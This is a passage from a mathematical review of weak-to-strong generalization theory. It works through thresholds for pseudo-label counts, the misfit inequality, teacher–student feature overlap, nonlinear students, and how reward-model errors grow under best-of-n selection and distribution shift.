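threshold = q_w + r_w − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r))

As n grows, the student's error rate tends to 0 if u is above the threshold and to 1/2 if u is below it. The teacher's error rate tends to 1/2 if p_w + 1 is below 2(q_w + r_w).

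The theorem also limits the number of pseudo-labels. It requires u < q + r and

u < (p + 1 + q + r − q_w − r_w)/2

Wu and Sahai impose the second condition for technical reasons but believe it is close to necessary.

In the example, the threshold is 1.45 − 0.2 = 1.25, so with n = 1,000 the student needs more than about 5,600 pseudo-labels. u must also stay below q + r = 1.7, which is stricter than the second cap of 2.125 and allows up to about 126,000 pseudo-labels. Within this range, the PGR tends to 1, as the teacher's accuracy tends to 50% and the student's to 100%.

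In this example the student does not need the teacher, because about n^0.8, or 250, true labels would be enough and the teacher used 1,000. In other settings, such as when the student's p is lowered from 3 to 2.3, the strong model fails on the teacher's n true labels but succeeds on enough of the teacher's pseudo-labels. With p at 2.3, a favored feature has only about 60 times the variance of the others, and the threshold rises to 1.55, or about 45,000 pseudo-labels. The gain must come from the additional inputs, but principal component analysis, the standard method for finding high-variance directions, would not find the favored directions from the inputs alone. It fails when u is below q + r.

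### A problem with the threshold

The theorem's threshold seems too high. It depends on the teacher through q_w and r_w but not p_w, although p_w affects the teacher's accuracy. Suppose the teacher in the example had the parameters (2, 0.9, 0.4). Its accuracy would tend to 100%, so its labels would be almost as good as true labels, and about n^0.8 true labels are enough. Yet under the theorem, the student would stay at chance with fewer than n^1.1 pseudo-labels.

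The cause appears to be a step in the proof that takes the teacher's direction from its coefficients alone. The teacher's output also depends on how much each feature varies, so each coefficient should be multiplied by the standard deviation of its feature. With that factor included, the estimate above gives a different threshold for teachers that tend to chance:

2(q_w + r_w) − p_w − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r))

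In the main example this is 1.2, or about 4,000 pseudo-labels instead of 5,600. The difference is small because this teacher barely favors any feature. The corrected threshold means that a pseudo-label with correlation ρ is worth ρ² true labels, so with ρ = n^(−0.2) the student needs n^0.4, or about 16, pseudo-labels in place of each true one.

The correction matters more for another of the paper's conclusions, that a model cannot improve by learning from its own labels. If the teacher and student both have parameters (2, 0.9, 0.7), the teacher's accuracy tends to chance, but by the corrected estimate the student succeeds when u is between 1.4 and 1.5. The second fit amplifies the favored features again, much as two rounds of ridge regression separate strong from weak directions more sharply than one. The corrected result agrees better with Zeinalpour and Najafi, whose student outperforms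 a teacher of exactly the same kind in regression.

### Why real transitions are gradual

Accuracy jumps from 50% to 100% only in the limit. The next table gives the estimate of R for the main example, using the corrected ρ.

| u | Pseudo-labels, n = 1,000 | Student accuracy | Pseudo-labels, n = 1 million | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 65% | 1 million | 58% |
| 1.2 | 4,000 | 75% | 16 million | 75% |
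| 1.5 | 32,000 | 89% | 1 billion | 96% |
| 1.7 | 126,000 | 94% | 16 billion | 99% |

At the threshold, accuracy is about 75% for any n. Away from it, accuracy approaches 50% or 100% slowly, as a small power of n, so the accuracy curve is still smooth even with a million true labels.

Wu and Sahai give this slow convergence as one reason experiments do not show a sharp transition. Their other reason is that a sharp transition essentially requires the truth to line up with a single eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which rarely happens. That condition is too strict. All favored features have the same variance, so any direction within their span is also an eigenvector, and rotating the axes turns it into a single favored feature. When the truth combines several features, the paper's calculation wrongly counts part of the true signal as contamination.

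A weaker version of their argument does hold. If part of the truth lies outside the favored features, the student cannot learn that part from so few labels, so its accuracy levels off below 100%. With 80% of the truth's squared length inside the favored span, the limit is about 85%. Real features are probably closer to this case of partial overlap.

In small simulations, Wu and Sahai trained eight teachers on 50 true labels each and 16 students per teacher on 50 to about 160 pseudo-labels, then tested them on 100 new inputs. The theorem predicts success for student parameters (2, 0.6, 0.6) and teacher parameters (1.4, 0.9, 0.5). In that setting, the teacher's accuracy was close to chance, and the student's rose with the number of pseudo-labels. The theorem predicts failure for student parameters (1.5, 0.6, 0.8) with the same teacher, and the student did fail. Strong models trained on the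 same number of true labels always did better than both the teacher and the student.

These results support the estimate of which settings work, but they can't show which version of the threshold is correct, because the two versions are the same for the simulated teacher. That teacher has p_w = q_w + r_w, which gives its "favored" features the same variance as all the others. The paper also lists one setting, with student parameters (2, 0.9, 0.4), as both a predicted success and a predicted failure, although the formula predicts success.

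Wu and Sahai also tried a classifier that averages the positive examples, which approximates the first few steps of gradient descent. It did much better than interpolation at these sample sizes. The two methods should agree in the limit, by step 1 of the calculation above, so the difference arises because fitting every label hurts performance in finite samples. This is another argument for early stopping.

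A network that learns its own features can also overfit in a benign or a harmful way. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), the student is a two-layer convolutional network with ReLU units that fits the teacher's pseudo-labels almost perfectly. When data are scarce, the outcome depends on the ratio *nμ*⁴/(*dσ*⁴), where *n* is the number of pseudo-labels, *μ* is the signal strength, *d* is the input dimension, and *σ* is the noise level. Overfitting is benign if this ratio is above one constant and harmful if it is below another.

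### Several labels per example

The result extends to multilabel classification, in which an example can belong to several classes, as when an image contains both a dog and a car. The student treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and Wu and Sahai prove that it succeeds under the same conditions as before.

They argue less formally that these multilabels can also train a model to pick the single best class. In some cases this works even though the strong model would fail if trained on the same number of correct single-class labels. With 100 classes, a single-class label is a positive example for only one class, so each class gets positive examples from about 1% of the data. A multilabel includes a yes-or-no label for every class, even if many of those labels are wrong.

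This compares label formats as much as it compares weak and strong supervision. A label that picks one of 100 classes contains at most 6.6 bits of information, while 100 yes-or-no answers can contain up to 100. Correct multilabels would be even better.

### When the student imitates the teacher

In the two-level model, the teacher's mistakes lie almost entirely in features that the student does not favor. The student would need far more than d pseudo-labels to learn those mistakes, and d is a billion in the example. Wu and Sahai expect, but have not proved, that the student would start imitating the mistakes with far fewer pseudo-labels if the student's features had a third, intermediate level of variance and the mistakes lay in the features at that level.

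A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the student's inputs have variance 100 along the true direction, x*, and 0.1 along another direction, v. A trillion other directions share a total variance of 100,000 and act like a ridge penalty. After x* and v are rescaled to variance 1, the teacher's output is 0.1x* + 0.995v, so its accuracy is 53%. A student trained on m pseudo-labels keeps a fraction sm/(sm + 100,000) of the teacher's coefficient along a direction with variance s.

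| Pseudo-labels | Fraction of x* retained | Fraction of v retained | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 97% |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 76% |
| 1 million | 1.00 | 0.50 | 56% |
| 100 million | 1.00 | 0.99 | 53% |

The student's features amplify the truth more than the mistake, so it learns the truth first. After that, it learns only the mistake from additional pseudo-labels. This happens later when the variance along v is smaller, which fits Wu and Sahai's expectation that weaker intermediate favoring widens the useful range.

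Zeinalpour and Najafi prove that regression has a similar upper limit on the useful number of pseudo-labels. In their random-feature model, the limit depends on whether features or pseudo-labels are scarcer. If the student has fewer features than pseudo-labels, its width determines how much of the teacher's error it filters out, and adding pseudo-labels only reduces estimation noise. So a narrow enough student could avoid the third phase, but one that is too narrow would also lose some of the true signal.

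### Why this does not break the lower bound

For least-squares teachers and shrinking students, a teacher with a squared error of 0.99 cannot produce a student with a squared error below 0.90. The student here can classify accurately without beating that limit, because accuracy depends only on the sign of its output. Its survival is about ρn^(u−q−r), which tends to zero because the theorem requires u < q + r. When the student succeeds, its contamination tends to zero even faster. Its output therefore has the right sign more and more often while shrinking towards zero, and its squared error tends to 1.

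With n = 1,000 and u = 1.5, the student's output in the main example is roughly 0.06x* plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Its accuracy is about 89%, but its squared error against labels of +1 and −1 is about 0.9, barely better than always predicting zero. Rescaling the output would reduce this error, but not below 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, even if the student had perfect accuracy. That is the lowest mean squared error with which a multiple of a Gaussian variable can predict the variable's sign.

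The bound does not cover this procedure, because its proof requires the labels to be shrinkage-optimal for the truth, meaning that scaling them towards zero never reduces their squared error. The teacher's hard labels have mean square 1, and at 58% accuracy their average product with the truth is only 0.16, so scaling them down does reduce their error. The weaker bound that Medvedev and colleagues prove for chains of students gives no limit here either, because a student with mean square 1 has a large enough norm to match the truth exactly.

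Minimum-norm interpolation guarantees shrinkage optimality only on the training inputs. On new inputs, this property can fail badly when there are about as many features as labels, because the coefficients then become very large.

In Wu and Sahai's regime, however, the teacher's raw output has the property once n is large enough. Its mean square is of order n^(1−p_w), and its average product with the truth is of order n^(1−q_w−r_w). The second is larger whenever the teacher gives its favored features more variance than the rest, since p_w then exceeds q_w + r_w. By a similar calculation, the student in the main example is shrinkage-optimal for its pseudo-labels. If the student were trained on the teacher's raw outputs instead of their signs, the bound would therefore apply for large n and keep the student's squared error near 1. The student's accuracy could still approach 100%, because using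 raw outputs changes the ratio of survival to contamination only by a constant factor.

Interpolation can also leave a smaller squared error. In an example from *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the teacher has a noisy version of the label y as a feature, √0.6·y + √0.4·ζ, where ζ is random noise, and the student has y itself. Both models also have many low-variance noise features. The teacher's error is about 0.4. The student fits the teacher's outputs almost exactly on the training inputs, but its error on new inputs is only about 0.16, or 0.4². The earlier analysis predicts the same error for a student whose only feature is the target. The student's useful feature has enough variance that its coefficient barely shrinks, so the student learns roughly 0.6y rather than a tiny multiple of y.

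## Gains from better features in the strong model

In the last example, the teacher's feature mixed the label y with noise, while the student's useful feature was y alone. The student could not reproduce the noise on new inputs, so it avoided that part of the teacher's error. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) prove more generally that a student that can represent the truth improves on its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

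### The misfit inequality

Let V be the set of functions that the student can learn. The theorem requires V to contain the true function f and to be convex, which means that every weighted average of two functions in V is also in V. The linear functions of a fixed set of features form a convex set, so the theorem covers the case where only the last layer of a network is trained. The teacher g can be any function.

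With unlimited pseudo-labels, the student h is the function in V with the lowest mean squared difference from g. That remaining difference is the misfit, and

student error ≤ teacher error − misfit

The proof again treats functions as vectors:

1. For any t between 0 and 1, the function h + t(f − h) is in V, so it cannot be closer to g than h is.
2. Writing this out and dividing by t gives t‖f − h‖² ≥ 2⟨g − h, f − h⟩. As t goes to zero, this becomes ⟨g − h, f − h⟩ ≤ 0, so the triangle with corners f, h and g has an angle of at least 90 degrees at h.
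3. The side opposite that angle therefore satisfies ‖g − f‖² ≥ ‖g − h‖² + ‖h − f‖², which is the inequality.

In the earlier example with target x₁, the teacher 1.1x₁ + 0.3x₂ has an error of 0.10 and its student, 1.1x₁, has an error of 0.01. The gain and the misfit are both 0.09, and they are always equal when V contains all linear functions of the student's features, as it does here. The gain can exceed the misfit if V has a boundary. For example, if the target is 0.8x₁, the teacher is 1.2x₁ and the student's coefficient cannot exceed 1, the student is x₁. The misfit is then 0.04, but the error falls by 0.12, from 0.16 to 0.04.

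The theorem requires the student's set of possible predictors to be convex, because otherwise the student can do worse than the teacher. Suppose the truth is 0, the teacher predicts 1.6, and the student can only predict 0 everywhere or 3 everywhere. The student picks 3 because it is closer to 1.6, so its squared error is 9, compared with the teacher's 2.56. Fine-tuning a whole network searches a set that is not convex, so the theorem does not cover it, although Charikar and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with non-convex sets.

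The misfit has to be measured on new inputs. In the example with the noisy feature, it is near zero on the training inputs but about 0.24 on new ones, which equals the whole gain (0.40 − 0.16).

A larger misfit also doesn't necessarily produce a better student. The teacher 1.1x₁ + 3x₂ has an error of 9.01 and gives its student a gain of 9, but the student is the same as before. Charikar and colleagues ask how to obtain teachers with large misfits. Such teachers would be useful only if the part of their error that the student inherits stayed small.

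They extend the theorem to finite samples and to students that can only approximate the truth, which adds error terms. One is of order √ε, where ε is the lowest error possible with the student's features, and the others shrink as N^(−1/4), where N is the number of pseudo-labels. For ε = 0.01 and N = 10,000, each term is about 0.1 before constants, as large as the teacher's entire error in the first example.

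*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) proves similar inequalities for Bregman divergences, a family of loss functions that includes squared error. For classification, the misfit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The result gives a training method that provably reduces the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, but a lower cross-entropy does not guarantee more correct answers.

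### When the student cannot represent the truth

If V does not contain f, a large misfit may mean that the student has thrown away real signal. *Accuracy Is Not Value*, by Romano Li and Xunfan Cai, gives an exact formula for this case. Let P keep the part of a function that the student's features can express, let Q keep the rest, and let e = g − f be the teacher's error. For least squares with unlimited pseudo-labels,

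student error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qf‖²

gain = ‖Qe‖² − ‖Qf‖² = misfit − 2⟨f, g − h⟩

The student's error includes all of Pe, none of Qe, and an added term Qf, the part of the truth that the student cannot represent. The misfit equals the gain only if the part of the teacher that the student discards is uncorrelated with the truth.

Unlabelled data cannot show whether the part of the teacher's output that the student discards is correct. In one of Li and Cai's examples, u, z and v are independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and the student can use u and z but not v. The teacher is 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z and the misfit is 1. If the truth is ½u + v, discarding v raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25. If the truth is −½u − v, discarding v lowers the error from 11.25 to 8.25. This teacher is worse than always predicting zero in both cases, but the same problem arises with good teachers. If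 a teacher outputs u + 0.3v, the 0.3v could be either knowledge or error.

When the student can represent the truth, the misfit measures the gain, but it still does not identify the best teacher. The teachers 1.1x₁ + 0.3x₂ and 0.8x₁ + 0.3x₂ both have a misfit of 0.09 with a student that uses only x₁. If the truth is x₁, the first teacher produces the better student (an error of 0.01, against 0.04). If the truth is 0.7x₁, the second does (0.01 against 0.16). A modest number of true labels can be enough to choose between them. Li and Cai show that choosing how to weight k teachers leaves at most k − 1 unknown directions to estimate, however many features the student has.

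For learners that also shrink their coefficients, such as ridge regression, the formula has one more term. The teacher's error can then partly cancel the student's shrinkage. For example, the best possible teacher in ridgeless regression inflates the strong coefficients.

Charikar and colleagues first tested the inequality on synthetic tasks. The teacher's features came from a two-layer network and the student's from an eight-layer network, both pretrained on related tasks. Across 100 new tasks, the gain was close to the misfit. When the eight-layer network taught the two-layer one, the misfit instead matched the increase in error. The formula predicts this for a nearly perfect teacher, because the parts of its labels that the student fails to fit are almost entirely correct. When the researchers cut pretraining from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each, the eight-layer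 network had the worse features and lost accuracy by learning from the two-layer one. The larger model is therefore not necessarily the "strong" one in this theory.

They also used three datasets of molecular properties. The student was a linear model on the features of MolBERT, a transformer pretrained on molecules, and the teachers used much smaller transformers. For one of these datasets, Lipop, they report results for eight teachers. In all eight cases, the student's gain over the teacher, measured as the reduction in error, was smaller than the misfit by 0.04 to 0.17.

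The difference between teacher error and misfit still ranked the students well. The reported averages give a rank correlation of 0.93, and the teacher with the smallest difference produced the best student. The practical value of this rule is doubtful, though, because calculating the teacher's error requires true labels, which could be used to score the students directly.

### Which mistakes the student repeats

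In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman look for a measure that requires no true labels. They split each model's features into principal directions, which the sample is large enough to estimate accurately, and a remainder, which can help fit the training labels but barely affects predictions on new inputs.

For a given model, let K be the N × N matrix of inner products between the principal features of the N pseudo-labelled inputs, divided by N. The matrix K(K + βI)^(−1) describes which label patterns the model can learn. As in ridge regression, it keeps a fraction s/(s + β) of the pattern along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue s. The parameter β combines the explicit penalty with the implicit penalty from the remaining feature directions. We write T for the teacher's matrix K(K + βI)^(−1), S for the student's, and y for the vector of true labels.

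1. The teacher outputs approximately Ty, so it misses (I − T)y.
2. The student learns from Ty instead of y. Its predictions therefore differ from those of the ceiling model, the strong model trained on true labels, by S(I − T)y.
3. The mean squared difference between the student and the ceiling model is ‖S(I − T)y‖²/N, up to an error that vanishes as the samples grow.

If the ceiling model is nearly perfect, this difference is the student's error. It is large only when the teacher misses something that the student's features can express.

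In the example with the noisy feature, the student inherits only part of the teacher's error. The teacher learns 0.6y + 0.49ζ, where ζ is the noise. Its error consists of the missing 0.4y, with a mean square of 0.16, and the spurious 0.49ζ, with a mean square of 0.24. The student avoids the noise term but still learns 0.6y, because the pseudo-labels contain no information that the coefficient on y should be 1.

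Since y is unknown in practice, Xue and colleagues use the worst case over all label patterns. Their overlap measure is ‖S(I − T)‖, the largest factor by which S(I − T) can stretch any vector. The difference between the student and the ceiling model is at most the square of this measure times the mean square of the labels. In the example, this bound is 0.40, no better than the teacher's error. A second version of the measure, ‖S(I − T)S‖, gives exactly 0.16.

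This measure avoids the feature-matching problem in Dong and colleagues' estimate of the correlation dimension. S and T are both N × N matrices for the same inputs, so the two networks can have any number of features.

The measure's main weakness is that it can saturate. Without regularization, a student with more principal directions than its teacher could express some pattern that the teacher cannot, and the measure would be exactly 1 even if that pattern were irrelevant to the task. The measure can distinguish between such teachers only because β dampens the weaker directions, so the choice of β matters a lot.

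### How well the overlap predicts a student's error

Xue and colleagues ran three sets of experiments on eight datasets, each with one fixed student and many teachers.

| Task | Strong student | Weak teachers | Part trained | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular properties | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | last layer | 3 |
| Moral judgements | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 text-embedding models | last layer | 2 |
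| Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | whole network | 3 |

In all three sets, the student's error tended to rise with the overlap measure. The third set is the hardest test of the theory, because full fine-tuning changes the features, which the theory assumes are fixed. For that set, Xue and colleagues used the activations of the pretrained networks, which worked better than the last layer alone. They tried 98 combinations of cut-offs and penalties per dataset and reported the best. The worst combination still gave a rank correlation of about 0.6, so the relationship does not depend on finding the best one. But picking the best combination requires knowing the students' errors, so the highest correlations overstate what one could achieve without labels.

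The measure also predicted the student's error better than model size did. Among the smaller language models, neither the number of activations nor the number of principal directions predicted this error well. Among the molecular models, some small teachers produced better students than larger teachers did, probably because the small teachers had more pretraining.

A harder test would compare the measure with the teacher's own accuracy as a predictor of the student's error. A teacher that misses less is usually both more accurate and better at training students, so the measure could predict the student's error without capturing anything specific to the pair. Each experiment uses a single student, so these results cannot rule this out. One could test it by comparing teachers of equal accuracy, or by checking whether the ranking of the same teachers changes with the student.

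### Mistakes that a student lacks the data or width to copy

A student with too few pseudo-labels to recover the teacher can also fail to reproduce a mistake that its features could express. Zeinalpour and Najafi call the scarcer of pseudo-labels and student features the "active bottleneck", because it determines how much of the teacher's error the student filters out. If features are scarcer, the student outperforms the teacher only above a certain width.

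P and S in the formulas above depend on the sample size as well as the network, because the sample size also determines what a student can express. A measure computed from pretrained features with one number of pseudo-labels may be wrong for a different number.

### When training changes the features

With fixed features, having a feature that the teacher lacks does not by itself help the student. If the target function is x₁ + x₂ and the teacher can use only x₁, the pseudo-labels contain no information about the contribution of x₂, so the student must learn it from another source.

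In the nonlinear model of Moniri and Hassani, the strong model's advantage comes from pretraining. The target is the sum of an "easy" function, which has a linear component, and a "hard" function, which does not. Each depends on a single direction of the input, as in x₁ + (x₂² − 1) with independent Gaussian inputs. Both models are two-layer networks, and each takes one gradient step on its first layer. This step moves the weights mainly along the average of label × input. In the example, this average is 1 along x₁ but 0 along x₂, because x₂³ − x₂ averages to 0.

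The teacher starts from random weights, so it learns only the easy direction. The student's first layer already contains the hard direction, and one training step on the teacher's labels adds the easy direction while keeping the hard one. Moniri and Hassani compare this to speaking a new language, where vocabulary is easy to learn but specific to the task, and reasoning is hard to learn but transfers from elsewhere.

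The result covers only one training step of the first layer and does not show that the student has a lower test error. Moniri and Hassani note that the student could forget the hard direction with more training. The paper also misstates the teacher's failure when it claims that the teacher's updated weights have almost no length along the hard direction. The network has a number of units proportional to the number of inputs, so its random starting weights already have substantial length in every direction. Only the change in the weights along the hard direction vanishes.

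In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun study a student without pretraining. Each input has three patches, two with signals and one with noise. An easy signal is a fixed vector for each class. A hard signal is a vector that appears with a plus or minus sign, so a linear teacher's responses to it cancel out. A ReLU network can use one unit for each sign.

The teacher is correct on almost all inputs with an easy signal, including those that also have a hard one, and guesses at random on inputs with only hard signals. Its error is therefore about half the share of inputs with only hard signals. The student learns the hard signals from the inputs that contain both types. Suppose 30% of inputs have one signal of each type and 30% have two hard signals. The teacher's labels consistently associate the hard signals with the right class in the first group, while right and wrong labels roughly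 cancel in the second. The student can therefore learn the hard signals even though the teacher cannot represent them.

Oh, Song and Yun prove two versions of this result. With scarce data, the threshold for benign overfitting also depends on the share of inputs with both types of signal. If that share falls by half, the student needs four times as many pseudo-labels. With abundant data, the student at a suitable stopping time predicts the true label of every training input, even those the teacher got wrong. Training longer can undo this. As the student becomes confident about the correctly labelled inputs, they contribute less to the gradient, and the wrong labels begin to dominate it. Oh, Song and Yun observe this later decline in experiments and explain it, but do not prove it.

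Their simulation shows all three outcomes. The teacher was 85.1% accurate, close to the 85% expected when 30% of inputs are hard-only. With 75 pseudo-labels the student did about as well as the teacher, and with 2,000 it did better. With 20,000 it became nearly perfect early on and then got worse. The theorems require inputs with both signals to far outnumber hard-only inputs, but the two were equally common here, so that condition may be stricter than necessary.

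They also tested MNIST digits, dimming some to make them hard and adding noise around the edges. The student's average advantage was −1.4 percentage points with 500 pseudo-labels, 2.4 with 1,000, 2.0 with 1,500, and about 0.7 with 2,000 or 2,500. This matches the predicted rise and fall. But each setting had only five runs, and the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 4 points, so the fall in particular could be chance.

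### Learning a reward model from a specialized teacher

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyzes a student trained for many gradient steps. The true reward is a sum of functions, one per task, each depending on a single direction in a d-dimensional space. The teacher is a small two-layer network that already approximates the reward for one task. The student is a larger two-layer network with a separate group of units for each task. Its pretraining has narrowed the target task's direction down to an s-dimensional subspace but hasn't identified the direction itself.

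The student trains on inputs drawn almost entirely from this subspace. The algorithm also clips the teacher's output z and replaces it with z·exp(z), which is approximately z + z² for small z. The squared term matters because the reward function can be so symmetric that its average product with any low-degree polynomial is zero. Squaring the reward function creates a quadratic component that gradient descent can use to find the direction.

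Awano and Suzuki prove that a constant fraction of the target task's units align with the right direction after about s^(3/2) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their teacher needs about d^(p/2) × s^((p−2)/2) samples, where p is the lowest degree of polynomial that correlates with the target's reward function. With d = 10,000, s = 100 and p = 4, the student needs roughly 1,000 samples and the teacher roughly 10 billion.

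The student also keeps its directions for other tasks if those tasks have more units than the target task and their units overlap little with the target's subspace. Ordinary fine-tuning on the true reward destroys directions that resemble the target's. This comparison does not show that weak labels are better than true ones, because ordinary fine-tuning also uses a different input distribution and does not transform the labels. True labels with the same inputs and transformation should work at least as well.

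The theorem guarantees alignment only down to an error no smaller than the teacher's own, so it does not show that the student beats its teacher on the target task either. It also requires the teacher's error to be at most about 1/√s. The student's advantage is that it learns the task quickly while keeping abilities the specialized teacher never had. The inputs come from the student's pretrained distribution, which stays fixed throughout, whereas optimizing against a learned reward would change that distribution.

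The table summarizes the three nonlinear analyses.

| Analysis | Pretrained in the student | Learned from weak labels | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moniri and Hassani | the hard direction | the easy direction | the first layer contains both after one step |
| *From Linear to Nonlinear* | nothing | easy and hard signals | near-zero test error with enough data, or with early stopping |
| Awano and Suzuki | subspaces for each task | the target direction | alignment after about s^(3/2) samples, with other tasks preserved |

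Only the second proves that the student's test error is lower than the teacher's.

### A teacher with unlimited clean data

Variance reduction and better features can both explain why a student makes fewer mistakes than its teacher, but they predict different results as the teacher's training set grows. In Dong and colleagues' theory of variance reduction, more true labels reduce the effect of label noise, so the student's gain over the teacher shrinks. If the teacher's errors come from its features instead, more labels bring it closer to the same wrong function, and the gain remains.

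The next table compares two earlier examples, each with unlimited pseudo-labels. The first is the worked example for the variance formula, with an overlap of 10 and noise variance 1. The second is the noisy-feature example, where we ignore the small effect of label noise.

| True labels | Teacher, variance example | Student, variance example | Teacher, feature example | Student, feature example |
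|---|---|---|---|---|
| 401 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 2,201 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 20,201 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

In the variance example, the student's error is always a twentieth of the teacher's, but the absolute gain goes to zero. If the student had any approximation error of its own, it would eventually do worse than the teacher. In the feature example, PGR stays at 0.6 if the ceiling model is perfect.

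The other analyses also differ in whether the student still gains when the teacher has unlimited clean data. Zeinalpour and Najafi's same-feature student gains nothing from such a teacher, because the teacher learns the truth exactly. Clean labels alone remove the gain, because the best ridge penalty is then zero and their ridgeless teacher already uses it. The student of Oh, Song and Yun keeps its advantage, since a linear teacher performs at chance on hard-only inputs no matter how many labels it has. The early-stopped student of Medvedev and colleagues also keeps its advantage, as their teacher already has unlimited clean data.

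This suggests a simple experiment in which both models stay fixed and the number of true labels increases until the teacher stops improving. Any gain that remains must come from something other than label noise. Dong and colleagues did part of this with face photographs, and PGR fell as they added true labels, which suggests that variance reduction explains some of the gain. They stopped before the teacher's error levelled off, where the two explanations differ most.

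## What every analysis holds fixed: the inputs and the teacher's errors

In every analysis so far, the student neither chooses its inputs nor influences how the teacher labels them, although extra true labels can improve the teacher.

| Analysis | Student's inputs | Sources of randomness | Can the student affect its inputs or labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeinalpour and Najafi | fresh draws from the teacher's distribution | both samples, noise in true labels, random features in one version | no |
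| Dong and colleagues | fresh draws from the teacher's distribution | both samples, noise in true labels | no |
| Ildiz and colleagues | fresh draws, possibly from a different distribution than the teacher's | both samples, noise in true labels, fresh noise added to the teacher's outputs | no |
| Moniri and Hassani (ridge) | fresh draws from the teacher's distribution | both samples, noise in true labels, the true coefficients | no |
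| Medvedev and colleagues; Oliveira and Paquette | unlimited draws from the teacher's distribution | first-layer weights | no |
| Wu, Chen and colleagues | fresh draws from the teacher's distribution | both samples, noise in true labels, features of both models | no |
| Wu and Sahai | fresh draws from the teacher's distribution | both samples | no |
| Charikar and colleagues | unlimited draws from one distribution | none in the main theorem | no |
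| Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman | fresh draws from the teacher's distribution | both samples | no |
| Oh, Song and Yun | fresh draws from the teacher's distribution | both samples, starting weights | no |
| Awano and Suzuki | draws from a distribution that represents the student's own outputs | samples, noise in true labels, starting weights | no, because that distribution stays fixed |

Awano and Suzuki come closest to a student that produces its own inputs, but nothing the student learns feeds back into them.

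### Independent noise and fixed errors

Some of these analyses add noise to the true labels, always independently for each example. But once the teacher is frozen, its error g(x) − f(x) is a fixed function of the input, so the teacher makes the same error every time it labels the same input.

Wu and Sahai explicitly rule out independent noise as the source of weak labels. Where Ildiz and colleagues add such noise to the teacher's outputs, the teacher's fixed error is still present.

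Dong and colleagues write that when the two models' features barely overlap, the teacher's error "can be viewed as independent label noise for the student". This fairly describes the error's effect on least squares, as in the earlier example where the target is x₁, the teacher is x₁ + 0.3x₂, and the student lacks x₂.

The description fails when the teacher's scores determine which inputs appear. If x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normals, the highest-scoring of 1,000 random inputs has an x₂ of about 0.93 on average. The teacher's error averages zero over all inputs but +0.28 on these highest-scoring inputs. Independent label noise would not make x₂ large.

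### What a change of inputs can cost

Developers usually use a trained reward model's scores to choose among a language model's outputs, or to train the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs. An output's score is its true value plus an error, so optimization favors outputs with a high true value and also outputs that the reward model overrates. The error function may stay the same, but the errors now matter on different inputs.

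A simple bound limits the damage. Suppose the theorem guarantees an average squared error of at most ε under the original distribution P. Let the optimized outputs follow a distribution Q, and suppose that no output is more than C times as likely under Q as under P. With e(x) for the scorer's error,

average of e² under Q = Σ Q(x)e(x)² ≤ Σ C·P(x)e(x)² ≤ Cε

For continuous outputs, densities replace probabilities. The bound needs no assumption about the shape of the error or about the method of optimization.

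In best-of-n selection, a model generates n independent candidates and a scorer picks the one it rates highest. Here C is at most n, because the winner can lie in a set A only if at least one of the n candidates does, and the probability of that is at most n times P(A). *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact distribution when no scores tie. The winner's rank u in the original distribution, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, has density nuⁿ⁻¹, which reaches n at the top. With 64 candidates, 47% of winners come from the top 1%.

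So if a student's average squared error is a tenth of its teacher's, its error bound under best-of-n selection is also a tenth of the teacher's. The bound, nε, is weak when n is large, and repeated selection weakens it further. If a model trains on the selected candidates and then generates the next set, C can reach nᵏ after k rounds, which is about a million for ten rounds of best-of-4 selection.

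The bound also requires the scorer to stay the same. It covers outputs that contain persuasive but false arguments, as long as the original distribution included such outputs often enough. But if one output changes how a human rater judges the next, the rater's error function changes and the bound no longer applies, even if C is 1.

### When the teacher learned from different inputs

Inputs can also change without any optimization. Suppose a minority group makes up 5% of the teacher's training data and 50% of the student's. Then C is 10, so the teacher's average squared error on the student's inputs could be ten times as high. If the minority is missing from the teacher's data, no finite C exists.

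Liu, Dong and Lei study this problem in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* Their example is telling cows from camels when most cows are in pastures and most camels are in deserts. The core features, which describe the animal, determine the label. The background features show whether the setting is typical. The teacher mixes the two sets of features more heavily than the student does, and it has to use noisy labels to learn that the background is irrelevant.

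Let η be the share of atypical backgrounds in each dataset. With unlimited pseudo-labels, and a student whose background features have nothing in common with the teacher's, their formulas reduce to

teacher error: p + (η_test − η_teacher)² × m

student error: 1 + (η_student − η_teacher)² × m

If the teacher's and student's data have the same minority share, the student always has a lower error than the teacher. If the shares differ, the student can have a higher error even with unlimited pseudo-labels. In one of the paper's cases, the minority share is 0.4 for the teacher, 0.1 for the student and 0.5 in the test data. Here p is one more than the number of background features the teacher uses, and m is the squared distance between the groups' average backgrounds, relative to the spread within a group. With p = 2 and m = 25, the teacher's error is 2.25 and the student's is 3.25, both in units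 of the label-noise variance times the number of core features per true label.

These formulas treat a change in the minority share as a shift in the average background, with the spread unchanged. But mixing two separate groups also widens the spread, which makes the effect of the background easier to estimate. Suppose the groups are as the paper defines them, there are many true labels, and the student's own background features do not separate the groups. A direct calculation then gives 2.07 for the teacher and 1.32 for the student, so the student does better in this case after all.

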